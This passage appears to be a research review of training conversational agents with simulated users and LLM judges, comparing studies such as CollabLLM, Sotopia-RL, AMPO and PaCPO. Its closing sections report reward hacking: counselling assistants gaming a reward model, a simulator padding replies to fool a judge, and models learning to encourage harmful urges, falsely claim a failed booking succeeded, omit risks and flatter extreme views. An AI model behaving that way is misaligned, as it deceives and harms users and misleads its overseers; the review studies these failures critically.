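| Training tasks | Documents, code and maths | Everyday requests from WildChat |
| Examples from a stronger model | GPT-4o's replies | None |
| Reward | Task success, length and interactivity, for each reply | Helpfulness, for the whole conversation |
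| Human comparison | Each person rates one assistant | Each person chooses between two replies at every turn |

The simulator's instructions can't explain the difference, because Suh and colleagues took them from CollabLLM. The amount of information the simulator has could matter, though, because training is more likely to reward questions when the simulated user has the finished article than when it has only a general aim.

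The reward is another plausible cause. Suh and colleagues' judge scores complete conversations using a helpfulness rubric that also comes from the CollabLLM paper, where Wu and colleagues used it for one of the single-reply rewards they wanted to improve on. The rubric rewards replies that are useful, clear and suited to the user's intent, with no penalty for length and no credit for asking questions. An assistant can score well by writing thorough drafts, and participants described the one trained with role-playing as thorough but stiff.

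But the same reward produced an assistant that people preferred when the simulated user was more realistic, so the reward can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps either improvement is enough. A realistic user may push the assistant to adapt even if the judge scores only helpfulness, and a reward for brevity and good questions may do the same even if the simulated user is too cooperative. Neither study tests this, which would require training an assistant with each combination of reward and simulator and testing all four with people.

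CollabLLM's other advantage is that all its versions learned from GPT-4o's replies, so people may have liked a small model that wrote more like a large one. In the simulated tests, imitation alone improved results little over prompting, scoring 35.2 on documents, 11.7% on code and 13.5% on maths. However, those tests can't measure how much people liked the style, and neither can the window comparison on documents, which also used only simulated users.

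Suh and colleagues' side-by-side format, which puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, could also account for part of the difference. But the format still showed a benefit from the learned simulator. The win rate of the assistant trained with it tended to rise in later turns, while that of the assistant trained with role-playing stayed around 50% throughout.

The two results may also be closer than they look. The upper end of Suh and colleagues' interval is a 54.9% win rate for the assistant trained with role-playing, and the true improvement in documents in the CollabLLM study could be very small. A modest benefit from role-playing simulators would be consistent with both results.

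The prompted model's results show that asking more questions isn't enough. Suh and colleagues' comparison shows that the simulated user matters when the assistant, reward and training method are held constant. The data can't separate the effects of the other factors, which are CollabLLM's reward, GPT-4o's example replies, the size of the assistant and the way people gave their opinions.

### Other assistants trained on whole conversations

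The image-generation study by M R, Cherep and colleagues avoids several of these problems. Its participants tried to match a reference image, so the researchers could measure success without relying on anyone's opinion. Training improved the match and reduced the number of questions, so a judge's preference for questions can't explain the improvement. It is the clearest evidence so far that training with simulated users can improve results and reduce effort for real users, although it covers only one kind of task.

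UserRL's test with people is much weaker evidence. Qian and colleagues recruited five doctoral students in computer science, who took part without pay and divided the tasks among themselves. The students judged the model's questions and guesses in two games. In one, the model had to work out what the user was thinking of, and in the other, the hidden twist in a story. Some students gave hints despite instructions not to reveal the answers.

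In the guessing game, training raised the smaller model's score from 20 to 25 of 41 tasks with GPT-4o as the user. Replacing GPT-4o with the students raised it to 32, so changing the user made a bigger difference than training the model. In the story game, the smaller model's score rose from 0.184 with GPT-4o to 0.295 with the students. No untrained model played with the students, so the test can't show whether training improved the model's play with people. An untrained model might have benefited from the hints just as much.

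*CollabBench* (2026) extends this kind of training to cooperative games, where the assistant has to act as well as talk. In one game, two players search a house for objects and bring them to a table, and in the other they cook together. Language models play the human partner with different personalities, such as an anxious, indecisive player who sends a lot of messages. The researchers had models play the games with various combinations of personality traits, then turned groups of similar behavior into player profiles. An LLM judge helped remove profiles whose reasoning didn't fit the personality or whose actions didn't fit the reasoning, and experts checked the rest.

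These partners made the games harder than a standard partner did. The house game took 9.3% more steps, and scores in the cooking game were 23.1% lower. The assistant's training reward combines efficiency over the whole game with a score at each step for how well it responds to its partner's feelings and personality. At each step the assistant also writes a message to its partner, even if it then chooses another action instead of sending it.

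Training improved average game scores by 19.5% over the base model, and ratings of helpfulness, trust and empathy by 24.4%. As with CollabLLM's interactivity score, the ratings measure something close to what the reward encouraged, so the game scores are the better evidence. The evaluation also uses simulated partners, so it doesn't show whether a real anxious teammate would find the assistant more considerate.

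The same doubt applies to *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which Suh and colleagues list among projects that rely on role-playing users.

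## Measuring whether a social agent reaches its goals

A conversation in SOTOPIA produces only a transcript, with no tests to pass or fail as there are for a program. Most results for social agents are therefore an LLM judge's ratings of transcripts. A high rating can come from a better agent, an easier counterpart or a more lenient judge.

### Sotopia-RL's headline result

Yu and colleagues report goal completion scores of 7.17 on the hard scenarios and 8.31 on all 90, with GPT-4o as both conversation partner and judge. The table compares these scores with those of other methods tested in the same way. EPO adds a separately trained model that suggests strategies to the agent. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMPO, which trains an agent to reason before it speaks.

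| Agent | All scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.19 | 6.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.42 | 6.64 |
| EPO | 8.41 | 6.81 |
| Sotopia-RL | 8.31 | 7.17 |
| AMPO | 8.60 | 7.50 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and EPO beat Sotopia-RL on the full set but not on the hard one, and AMPO beats it on both. Yu and colleagues call the comparison with AMPO unfair because AMPO writes more than 640 tokens per utterance, mostly reasoning that the counterpart never sees. The extra tokens raise the cost of running AMPO, but it still gets better results.

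Sotopia-RL leads GPT-4o by only 0.20 on the hard scenarios. Repeated tests can differ by more than that, since the paper also reports a score of 7.39 for the same agent with the same counterpart and judge.

Yu and colleagues also argue that Sotopia-RL must have learned more than it could have by imitating GPT-4o, since imitation could at best match GPT-4o's performance. In AMPO's experiments, however, imitation alone reached 7.15, using examples that came from an expert model and included written reasoning. A small model can therefore overtake GPT-4o without reinforcement learning if its examples are good enough.

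### Five counterparts and five judges

Yu and colleagues then varied the counterpart and the judge on the hard scenarios. The last two columns show agents trained on the goal alone and agents trained on the full reward, which combines goal, relationship and knowledge.

| Counterpart | Judge | Behaviour cloning | Goal only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-cloned model | GPT-4o | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 |
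| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 |
| Behaviour-cloned model | GPT-4 | 6.76 | 7.35 | 8.25 |
| Behaviour-cloned model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.06 | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| Behaviour-cloned model | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 | 7.05 | 7.75 |
| Behaviour-cloned model | Qwen2.5-72B | 7.19 | 7.49 | 8.05 |

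(The fifth judge is GPT-4o, which gave the full reward 7.81 in the main experiment with the behaviour-cloned counterpart and 7.75 here.)

The agent trained on the full reward scores highest in every row, which is good evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on one judge or one counterpart. But its gain over behaviour cloning varies a lot, from 1.48 points when it talks to GPT-4o to only 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training on the goal alone made the agent slightly worse with Qwen2.5-72B and clearly worse with DeepSeek-V3.

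The table also shows why scores from different tests can't be compared. $G(\pi, c, j)$ is the average score of agent $\pi$ with counterpart $c$ and judge $j$, and changing $c$ or $j$ can shift it by different amounts for different agents. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4 as the judge raises Sotopia-RL's score by 0.44 and leaves behaviour cloning's unchanged. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude as the counterpart lowers Sotopia-RL's score by 0.68 and raises behaviour cloning's by 0.63. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each counterpart and judge therefore can't correct the scores of both agents, so a fair comparison has to use the same counterpart, judge and scenarios for each.

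### What people thought of the conversations

Four annotators rated transcripts without knowing how each agent had been trained. They read 28 conversations for each training method, two per hard scenario, and two annotators rated each conversation.

| Agent | GPT-4o's rating | Human rating | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
| Goal-only reward | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
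| Full reward | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

GPT-4o scored the agent trained with the full reward 0.60 higher than the one trained with the goal-only reward, while people scored it just 0.09 higher. The gain was at least 0.56 with all five LLM judges, so human and LLM scores may reflect different things. People did score the full-reward agent 0.48 higher than SOTOPIA-π, about half the difference in GPT-4o's scores for the same comparison.

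The human sample is small, however. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups of 28 is about 1 point, so the true difference between the two rewards could be 0.60 or zero. GPT-4o's averages are also the same as those for the main experiment's 140 conversations, so some of the disagreement may come from which 28 conversations people read. Yu and colleagues also had annotators rate the behaviour-cloned model but don't report the result.

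The correlations measure how well GPT-4o and people agree about which conversations went better, and agreement is highest for the full reward. This is encouraging, but correlations don't show whether GPT-4o's ratings are too high or too low overall. A judge that added two points to every human rating would still have a perfect correlation with the human ratings.

Yu and colleagues conclude that there was no reward hacking, which they define as improvement that appears only with a particular counterpart, appears only with a particular judge, or fails to carry over to interactions with people. Their tests make the first two unlikely, at least among language models. They did not test the third, because the annotators only read conversations between models. The human ratings suggest that training on the goal helped, but provide almost no evidence that adding relationship and knowledge improved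 the agent further. The gap between GPT-4o's scores and human scores also grew, which would be expected if the agent had partly learned to raise GPT-4o's scores without getting better. Wang, Yu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained SOTOPIA-π.

### Leaked secrets and longer speeches

The full reward leaves out four of SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, including whether the agent keeps its character's secret. On the full set of scenarios, the secret score fell from −0.09 with behaviour cloning to −0.61 with this reward, on a scale from −10 to 0. Over the 180 test conversations, that is equivalent to 11 complete leaks, up from fewer than two, though more conversations could have had some leak. With unequal weights on the three rewarded dimensions, the score fell further, to between −0.74 and −1.31.

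Training on any one of these dimensions alone kept the secret score between −0.03 and −0.06, so the problem appears only when they are combined. Perhaps an agent that tries to bond, learn and persuade at once reveals more. The drop doesn't show in the overall score because that score averages seven dimensions. A fall of 0.52 in secret keeping lowers the average by only 0.07, which gains on other dimensions more than offset.

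The agent also talks much more.

| | Behaviour cloning | SOTOPIA-π | Goal only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per utterance | 37 | 36 | 52 | 77 |
| Turns per conversation | 14.4 | 10.8 | 19.4 | 19.6 |

Conversations stop after 20 turns, and the trained agents nearly always reach that limit. If the two parties take equal turns, the agent trained with the full reward writes about 2.8 times as many words per conversation as the behaviour-cloned one. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of richer, more sustained interaction, in contrast to agents that collapse into short stock replies. But LLM judges may give longer arguments higher scores, which would help explain why their ratings showed a bigger improvement than people's did. A test with a limit on length could settle this.

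Yu and colleagues also checked the agent's general safety. The agent continued ordinary prompts with toxic text less often than the behaviour-cloned model and did equally well on common-sense moral questions. Neither test involves a private goal or a counterpart, so the results can't show what the agent will do to win a negotiation.

### Sotopia-RL and SocialRL under the same conditions

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published SocialRL, which trains on complete conversations with a score for every turn. They compared it with their own reimplementations of earlier methods. Every agent in the table except GPT-5.5 starts from Qwen2.5-7B. Each column shows results with a different counterpart, and the scores are goal completion on the hard scenarios, as judged by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

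| Agent | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-35B | GPT-5.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.38 | 4.03 | 4.58 | 4.18 | 4.55 |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.17 | 3.94 | 4.49 | 5.11 | 4.68 |
| Sotopia-RL | 6.92 | 4.68 | 4.43 | 4.34 | 5.09 |
| SocialRL | 6.34 | 6.06 | 6.03 | 5.54 | 5.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.49 | 8.77 | 7.75 | 6.95 | 7.99 |

Sotopia-RL's average of 5.09 isn't directly comparable with the 7.17 in the original paper because the judge and the counterparts both differ. Its average lead of 0.41 over behaviour cloning is more useful. Nearly all of that lead comes from conversations with the weakest counterpart, where Sotopia-RL even beats SocialRL. With GPT-5.5 as the counterpart, it scores 0.77 below behaviour cloning.

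In the original tests, too, Sotopia-RL scored best with counterparts from the Qwen2.5 family, to which it belongs. It may have learned tactics that work on similar models, or these counterparts may concede more easily. Wang and colleagues also had an interest in their own method performing better, and a reimplementation can miss important details. When Feng and colleagues ran Sotopia-RL for their work on SAVOIR, it also scored below the original result.

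All four models trained with SocialRL improved on average across the four counterparts. The table gives their scores before and after training. SOTOPIA-π here means 259 held-out scenarios from the project of that name. AgentSense contains scenes based on film and television scripts, often with more than two characters, and the agent may also have to infer private information. Scores on both benchmarks are the share of goals reached.

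| Starting model | SOTOPIA-π | AgentSense | SOTOPIA, all | SOTOPIA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3% → 52.3% | 58.4% → 66.7% | 5.78 → 6.95 | 4.55 → 5.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.8% → 54.7% | 73.3% → 80.5% | 7.49 → 7.78 | 6.68 → 7.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% → 59.6% | 86.0% → 87.2% | 7.57 → 8.00 | 6.72 → 6.89 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.5% → 52.3% | 46.3% → 68.1% | 5.60 → 7.42 | 5.82 → 6.67 |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 69.0% | 91.7% | 8.66 | 7.99 |

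Wang and colleagues summarise this as an average gain of 9.2 percentage points, counting one point on the 10-point scale as ten percentage points. Without Gemma, the smallest model, the average gain is 6.4 percentage points. On each benchmark, the best of the trained models still scores below GPT-5.5, by 9.4 percentage points on SOTOPIA-π, 4.5 percentage points on AgentSense, and 0.66 and 0.92 points out of 10 on the two SOTOPIA sets.

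Averaging also obscures a weakness against strong counterparts. On the hard scenarios with GPT-5.5 as the counterpart, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 1.36 and Llama's by 0.06 but lowered Qwen3-8B's by 0.64 and Gemma's by 0.83, for an average change of almost zero. On the other benchmarks, training usually helped against GPT-5.5 too.

Wang and colleagues had three annotators rate 100 conversations. The annotators' average ratings correlated with the judge's goal scores at 0.93, higher than in Yu and colleagues' study. But as before, a high correlation can't show whether training widened the gap between the judge's scores and people's.

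Even when people agree with a judge's scores, those scores depend on what counts as reaching a goal. In one SOTOPIA-π scenario, Ethan wants to get Benjamin to play a board game faster without upsetting him. When the untrained model plays Ethan, it mostly agrees with whatever Benjamin says. Benjamin himself proposes a one-minute limit, and the judge gives Ethan 0. When the SocialRL agent plays Ethan, it suggests a timer, accepts Benjamin's offer of ninety seconds, and gets full marks. The SocialRL agent was clearly more effective, but Benjamin offered to play faster in both conversations.

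### Agents that reason before they speak

AMPO gives the agent four modes for preparing an utterance. The agent can answer immediately, consider the counterpart's intention first, work out a strategy from the history and both parties' positions, or simulate the outcomes of several strategies. It learns these modes by imitating an expert model, then learns when to use each one through reinforcement learning.

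To GRPO's usual comparison between replies, AMPO adds a comparison between modes. For reply $i$ in mode $m(i)$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\bar r_{m(i)} - \mathrm{mean}(\bar r)}{\mathrm{std}(\bar r)} + \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of the reply and $\bar r_m$ is the average reward of replies in mode $m$. Suppose two immediate replies earn 0.6 and 0.7, and two carefully planned ones earn 0.7 and 0.8. The two replies that earned 0.7 would have the same advantage, zero, under GRPO. In AMPO the immediate one gets −1 and the planned one +1, because planning worked better on average. If all the replies earn the same reward, the first term instead favours the mode that uses fewer tokens.

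With GRPO, the agent used the most elaborate mode almost every time. With AMPO, the agent used that mode in 53% of turns at the start of a conversation, when neither party had got what it wanted, and mostly answered immediately near the end. This reduced output from 905 tokens per turn to 647.

The headline claim is that AMPO beats GPT-4o by 15.6% on the hard scenarios. This compares a Llama-based AMPO agent talking to itself (8.06) with GPT-4o talking to itself (6.97), so the conversation partner changes along with the agent. When both talk to GPT-4o, the AMPO agent scores 7.68 against 6.97, a lead of 10.2%.

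Reasoning seems to help once a model has been trained for it. In self-play on the hard scenarios, an agent limited to immediate answers scored 7.08, while one that always used the most elaborate reasoning mode scored 7.62. Without such training, general reasoning models of the time did no better than GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1 scored 6.65 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.20 with GPT-4o as the counterpart. AMPO's developers found that these models' reasoning often strayed from the social goal and went in circles.

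AMPO also penalises long answers, because agents in early experiments wrote more without negotiating better. Removing this penalty raised output to 1,617 tokens per turn and lowered the judge's goal score from 7.85 to 7.56. This makes it less likely that length alone explains Sotopia-RL's high scores, although the two agents differ in many other ways.

Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, split each turn into two steps. The model first thinks and writes a strategy, then writes a reply from that strategy without seeing the earlier thinking. An LLM estimates how close the agent is to its goal before and after the reply. If the estimate rises from $s$ by $g$ points, the reward is

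$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{10 - s}\right)$$

and if it falls, $g$ is negative and the divisor is $s$. Going from 6 to 8 earns 0.75, because the reply covers half the remaining distance. Going from 6 to 4 earns 0.33.

LLM scores vary a little even between nearly identical replies, so the method uses the goal reward only if the scores of the candidate replies differ by more than a set amount. Otherwise it rewards the replies that follow the strategy most closely. A separate multiplier discourages the agent from repeating its previous utterance.

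With GPT-4o as counterpart and judge, this agent scored 7.65 on the hard scenarios and 8.78 on the full set, ahead of AMPO on both. Imitation alone scored 7.11 on the hard scenarios, and adding reinforcement learning with only the goal reward raised this to 7.23. In AMPO's experiments, ordinary GRPO raised the score from 7.15 after imitation to 7.20. Both gains are small, which is consistent with Yu and colleagues' result for rewards given before the counterpart has answered.

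For one of the additional rewards, an LLM predicts how both parties would behave later in the conversation if the agent followed a given strategy, and scores the likely result. Without this reward, the agent's score fell from 7.63 to 7.20. The method is similar to CollabLLM's forward sampling but takes less compute, because the LLM predicts what would happen in the next turns instead of simulating them. Removing either of two goal-related rewards lowered the score by about as much, so the experiment can't show that looking ahead mattered most.

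### Checking the agreement as well as the conversation

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced HICO-Bench, a test that relies less on a judge's overall impression. It contains 180 everyday situations in which two agents, each with private information, must agree on a plan, such as splitting a repair bill, finding a time to meet, or deciding whether a consultant may approve extra work. After the conversation, each agent separately fills in a form describing what they agreed.

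A program then checks what Kang and colleagues call Feasibility, which is whether the two forms match and the plan meets both parties' private conditions. An LLM judge checks Integrity, which is whether the conversation supports the plan. An agent fails this check if it invents authority it doesn't have, gets a fact wrong without correcting it, repeats itself without making progress, lets formatting text appear in the conversation, or records something different from what it said. A conversation that passes both checks is a Verified Success.

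Every situation comes in two versions that differ in one private fact, and no plan works in both. In one situation, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. Leo should review her slides if she can attend and present in her place if she can't, but he doesn't know which is true. Offering to take over may sound supportive, but it is wrong in the version where she can attend.

Kang and colleagues tested 13 models with Qwen3-8B as the counterpart. They also had an LLM judge give SOTOPIA's usual goal score. The table shows seven of the models. Of the conversations with a goal score of at least 8, the last column gives the share that fail verification.

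| Model | Goal score | Feasibility | Integrity | Verified Success | High-scoring conversations that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 49.6% | 25.8% | 20.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 62.1% | 63.3% | 51.3% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 73.8% | 56.7% | 52.1% | 46.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.65 | 73.8% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.63 | 81.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 87.5% | 86.3% | 80.8% | 18.5% |
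| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 87.1% | 86.7% | 82.5% | 16.7% |

Across all 13 models, 36% of the high-scoring conversations fail. The goal score also separates strong models poorly. Every model except Qwen3-8B scores between 9.12 and 9.75, but their Verified Success ranges from 50% to 83%. GPT-5.6 Luna has a higher goal score than Gemini 3.7 Flash but succeeds 30 percentage points less often.

Some failures are not the goal judge's mistake, because the goal score concerns one agent, while verification also fails if the counterpart fills in its form incorrectly. Qwen3-8B is a weak counterpart and may do this often. But every model was paired with it, and the best models still succeeded more than 80% of the time, so a careful agent can prevent most of these failures. Qwen3.8-Max both gave the goal scores and checked Integrity, and asking it specific questions about the recorded plan evidently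 revealed problems that its overall rating missed.

### Training on verified outcomes

Verification provides a reward at the end of a conversation, and Kang and colleagues' training method, PaCPO, uses the paired versions to share it out. The final reward is

$$R = 0.8F + 0.2I$$

where $F$ and $I$ are 1 if the conversation passes Feasibility and Integrity, and 0 otherwise. The agent plays the same role in both versions. After each of its turns, the algorithm asks it privately what plan it would record if the conversation ended there, and checks that plan against both versions. The resulting score for turn $t$ in version $i$ is

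$$\Phi_{i,t} = 0.25\,M_{ii} + 0.10\,(M_{ii} - M_{ij})$$

$M_{ii}$ is 1 if the agent's current plan works in the version where the agent formed it, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the plan formed in the other version would also work there. The second term counts only once the agent has access to the decisive fact in both conversations. The reward for each turn before the last is the change in $\Phi$ since the previous turn, and the reward for the last turn is $R$ minus the sum of the earlier rewards.

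The table applies this to Leo. In both versions, he first plans to review the slides, then learns whether Maya can attend, and finally records a plan that passes both checks.

| Leo's situation | Reward if Maya can attend | Reward if she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to review the slides without knowing | 0.25 | 0 |
| Knows the answer and has the right plan | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Records the final plan | 0.65 | 0.65 |
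| Total | 1 | 1 |

The total always equals $R$, so the agent can't earn more by prolonging the conversation. SocialRL's turn scores lack this safeguard.

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 384 conversations and tested it on 240 new tasks. The agents in the last two rows first imitated a stronger model's successful conversations.

| Training | Feasibility | Integrity | Verified Success | Goal score |
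|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 25.8% | 20.4% | 7.47 |
| PPO | 50.0% | 33.8% | 25.0% | 7.58 |
| GRPO | 52.9% | 31.3% | 26.3% | 7.83 |
| PaCPO | 52.9% | 35.4% | 28.3% | 7.83 |
| Imitation | 46.3% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 7.35 |
| Imitation, then PaCPO | 48.8% | 36.3% | 31.7% | 7.29 |

A developer who relied on the goal score would choose the wrong agent here. The agent with the highest Verified Success has the lowest goal score in the table, below the untrained model's.

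PaCPO raised the number of successful tasks from 49 to 68 out of 240. If the tasks are independent, the 95% interval for the improvement is roughly 0 to 16 percentage points. GRPO succeeded on 63 tasks, and a difference of five is too small to show that PaCPO is better. GRPO also trained on only half as many situations, because it needs more conversations about each one. Each method had only one training run. When Kang and colleagues removed parts of PaCPO, such as the comparison between versions, it succeeded on five or six fewer tasks, a difference that could also be due to chance.

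Most of the improvement is in Integrity, which depends on an LLM judge and makes up only a fifth of the reward. Feasibility, which a program checks, rose by 3.3 points. In one example, two people need a shared table at different times, with a four-minute gap between them. The untrained agent wrongly tells its counterpart that the times overlap, and the counterpart accepts this, yet both record a plan that works. The PaCPO agent notices the gap and gets agreement on it. Only the PaCPO agent's conversation counts as a success, although the final plans are identical.

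The Integrity judge appears reasonably reliable. A second model, Kimi-K3, matched it on 90% of 240 decisions, and two experts who read 48 conversations agreed with it 82% of the time. The experts agreed with the program's Feasibility results every time. They also compared how adequately the agents helped their counterparts, choosing PaCPO in 8 of 24 pairs and the untrained agent in 5. In another 8 pairs, they found neither adequate.

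Nine of the 19 additional successes came from one type of task, agreeing on a quantity such as the number of apple crates to buy. Verified Success on cost-splitting tasks stayed at 17.5%. PaCPO's agents produced a workable split 78% of the time, but the conversation rarely supported it.

Kang and colleagues also trained agents separately on CaSiNo, where two campers divide food, water and firewood. PaCPO raised the share of negotiations that ended in agreement from 36% to 64%, though PPO reached 60%. They then took the agents trained on HICO-Bench and tested them in SOTOPIA without further training. The PaCPO agent got the highest goal scores both in self-play and with GPT-4o as the counterpart.

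### No tests in conversation with people

None of these trained agents has talked to a person in a published test. In all five projects, people only read what models had written.

| Agent | What people did |
|---|---|
| Sotopia-RL | Four annotators rated 28 conversations per training method |
| SocialRL | Three annotators rated 100 conversations |
| AMPO | Three annotators compared finished conversations in pairs |
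| Hierarchical reasoning | Three linguistics students picked the best strategies and replies for 50 situations |
| PaCPO | Two experts reviewed 48 conversations |

In AMPO's evaluation, annotators preferred it to GRPO, imitation and an earlier method on goals, relationships and material benefits, and its developers found no reward hacking in the transcripts. The linguistics students compared only variants of a single method, with the two steps trained either together or one after the other, so their choices don't show whether that method beats AMPO or Sotopia-RL.

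Someone reading a dialogue can judge whether the buyer got a good price, but not whether a real seller would have accepted it. Annotators in Yu and colleagues' study also saw both parties' private goals, which a participant wouldn't see. And a person might quit after three 77-word turns, while a model will continue through ten. SOTOPIA supports human players, and Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 with them, but Yu and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

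## Checking for gamed rewards and manipulation

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers intended. In dialogue training, a policy can do this by writing what the judge overrates, by relying on habits of the simulator that people don't share, or by winning people's approval in harmful ways. An agent that exploits a judge or simulator will usually disappoint real users, but one that exploits people may get excellent ratings from them, which makes the problem harder to notice.

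Training raises the expected value of the measured reward, $\hat R$, which may differ from what the designers want, $R$. The clearest sign of reward hacking is that $\mathbb{E}[\hat R]$ keeps rising while $\mathbb{E}[R]$ falls. Nobody can measure $R$ directly in an open conversation, so researchers track a second measure that isn't used in training.

### Reward hacking with simulated patients

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling assistant against a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. In the main experiment, the assistant wrote single replies to recorded conversations. The second measure, MindEval, uses one language model to play a patient for ten turns and another to rate the counsellor from 1 to 6.

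| Training | Reward-model score, late in training | MindEval, best checkpoint | MindEval, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Reward model with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |

With the reward model alone, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. MindEval scores fell most on the criterion for natural, unformulaic language, from 3.29 to 2.52. Stopping at the best checkpoint, which requires only an outside test, would have avoided 0.30 of the 0.45-point gap between the two methods.

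Baldo and colleagues then tried multi-turn training. A language model played the patient, and the assistant wrote up to four replies per conversation. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and every reply received the conversation's average score as its reward. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing, even though the reward model could see when the assistant repeated itself. The assistant asked several questions at once, offered menus of techniques, and asked patients to choose between its own interpretations of their feelings.

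One such question does little harm, but asking them in every reply turns the conversation into a questionnaire. CollabLLM's interactivity score, which favours questions, could encourage the same habit. Baldo and colleagues' experiment shows that training on whole conversations doesn't prevent reward hacking. However, it didn't test a reward for how the patient was doing at the end, because the reward model scored every reply before the patient had answered it.

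Their remedy, Dynalize, updates the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores, looks for flaws that the high-scoring ones share, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model checks every reply against the current list, and the reward becomes

$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5\,k$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $k$ is the number of penalties the reply triggers. The single-turn run produced 20 penalties and the multi-turn run 13. In the multi-turn run, MindEval scores stayed high with the penalties in place. Each penalty counts only once per conversation there, so after one stacked question the next three are free.

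The model that wrote the penalties, GLM 5.2, also played the patient and judged MindEval, so the test may have favoured Dynalize. When Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same single-turn conversations, the gaps were 0.46 and 0.64 points, at least as large as the original 0.45. All three judges are language models, though, so this doesn't show that patients would prefer Dynalize.

Fixing the reward model beforehand didn't work. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs that favoured replies without the known flaws to the original 30,000 or so examples. The new reward model was as accurate as the old one on held-out preferences, at about 78.6%, and the policy hacked it too. Most of the resulting flaws were new, including one-word farewells such as "Night.", but stacked questions and option menus came back even though the extra pairs had targeted them. Gul and colleagues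 had more success by retraining their naturalness classifier throughout training.

### Judges that reward saying everything

An LLM judge can be easy to exploit even when it is given the correct answer. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. An LLM judge scored each prediction on how similar its meaning was to the person's actual words and whether it included all the same information.

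The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model got worse at predicting people. It wrote long monologues, repeated what others had just said, asked needless questions, and put several alternative replies in brackets. A completeness score encourages these tricks because a reply that covers every possibility is likely to include what the person said. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some tricks but led to others.

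| Training | Average log-probability of people's real replies | Chosen over the real reply by human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning before each reply | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation of real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood of real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

Letting the model reason before replying made the hacking worse when the judge supplied the reward, but helped when the reward was the likelihood of the real reply. Gandhi and colleagues had checked beforehand that the judge's scores agreed fairly well with those of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. However, they checked this on ordinary replies, whereas training pushes the model toward unusual replies that the judge scores wrongly. The tricks worked less well on Opus 4.5, which they considered too expensive to use in training.

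### Exploiting the simulated user

When a program checks the reward, the policy has no judge to fool, but it can still exploit the simulator. For example, a simulated customer might patiently correct every wrong guess, which would teach the agent to guess instead of ask.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) trains customer-service agents by comparing the final database with the correct one. Its 32-billion-parameter agent completed 79.5% of tasks on τ²-bench, up from 40.7% before training. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain depends on that simulator. This matters because Suh and colleagues' cross-tests found differences between assistants that did not appear with the training simulator.

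### Learning to target vulnerable users

The first clear demonstration that this kind of training can produce manipulation came from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and rewarded it for approval from simulated users. In each round, the model learned from its best-rated and worst-rated conversations. The users in four situations approved of the wrong things:

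| Situation | What earns approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat about a harmful urge, such as drug use | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Apparent success, since the user can't see the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
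| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

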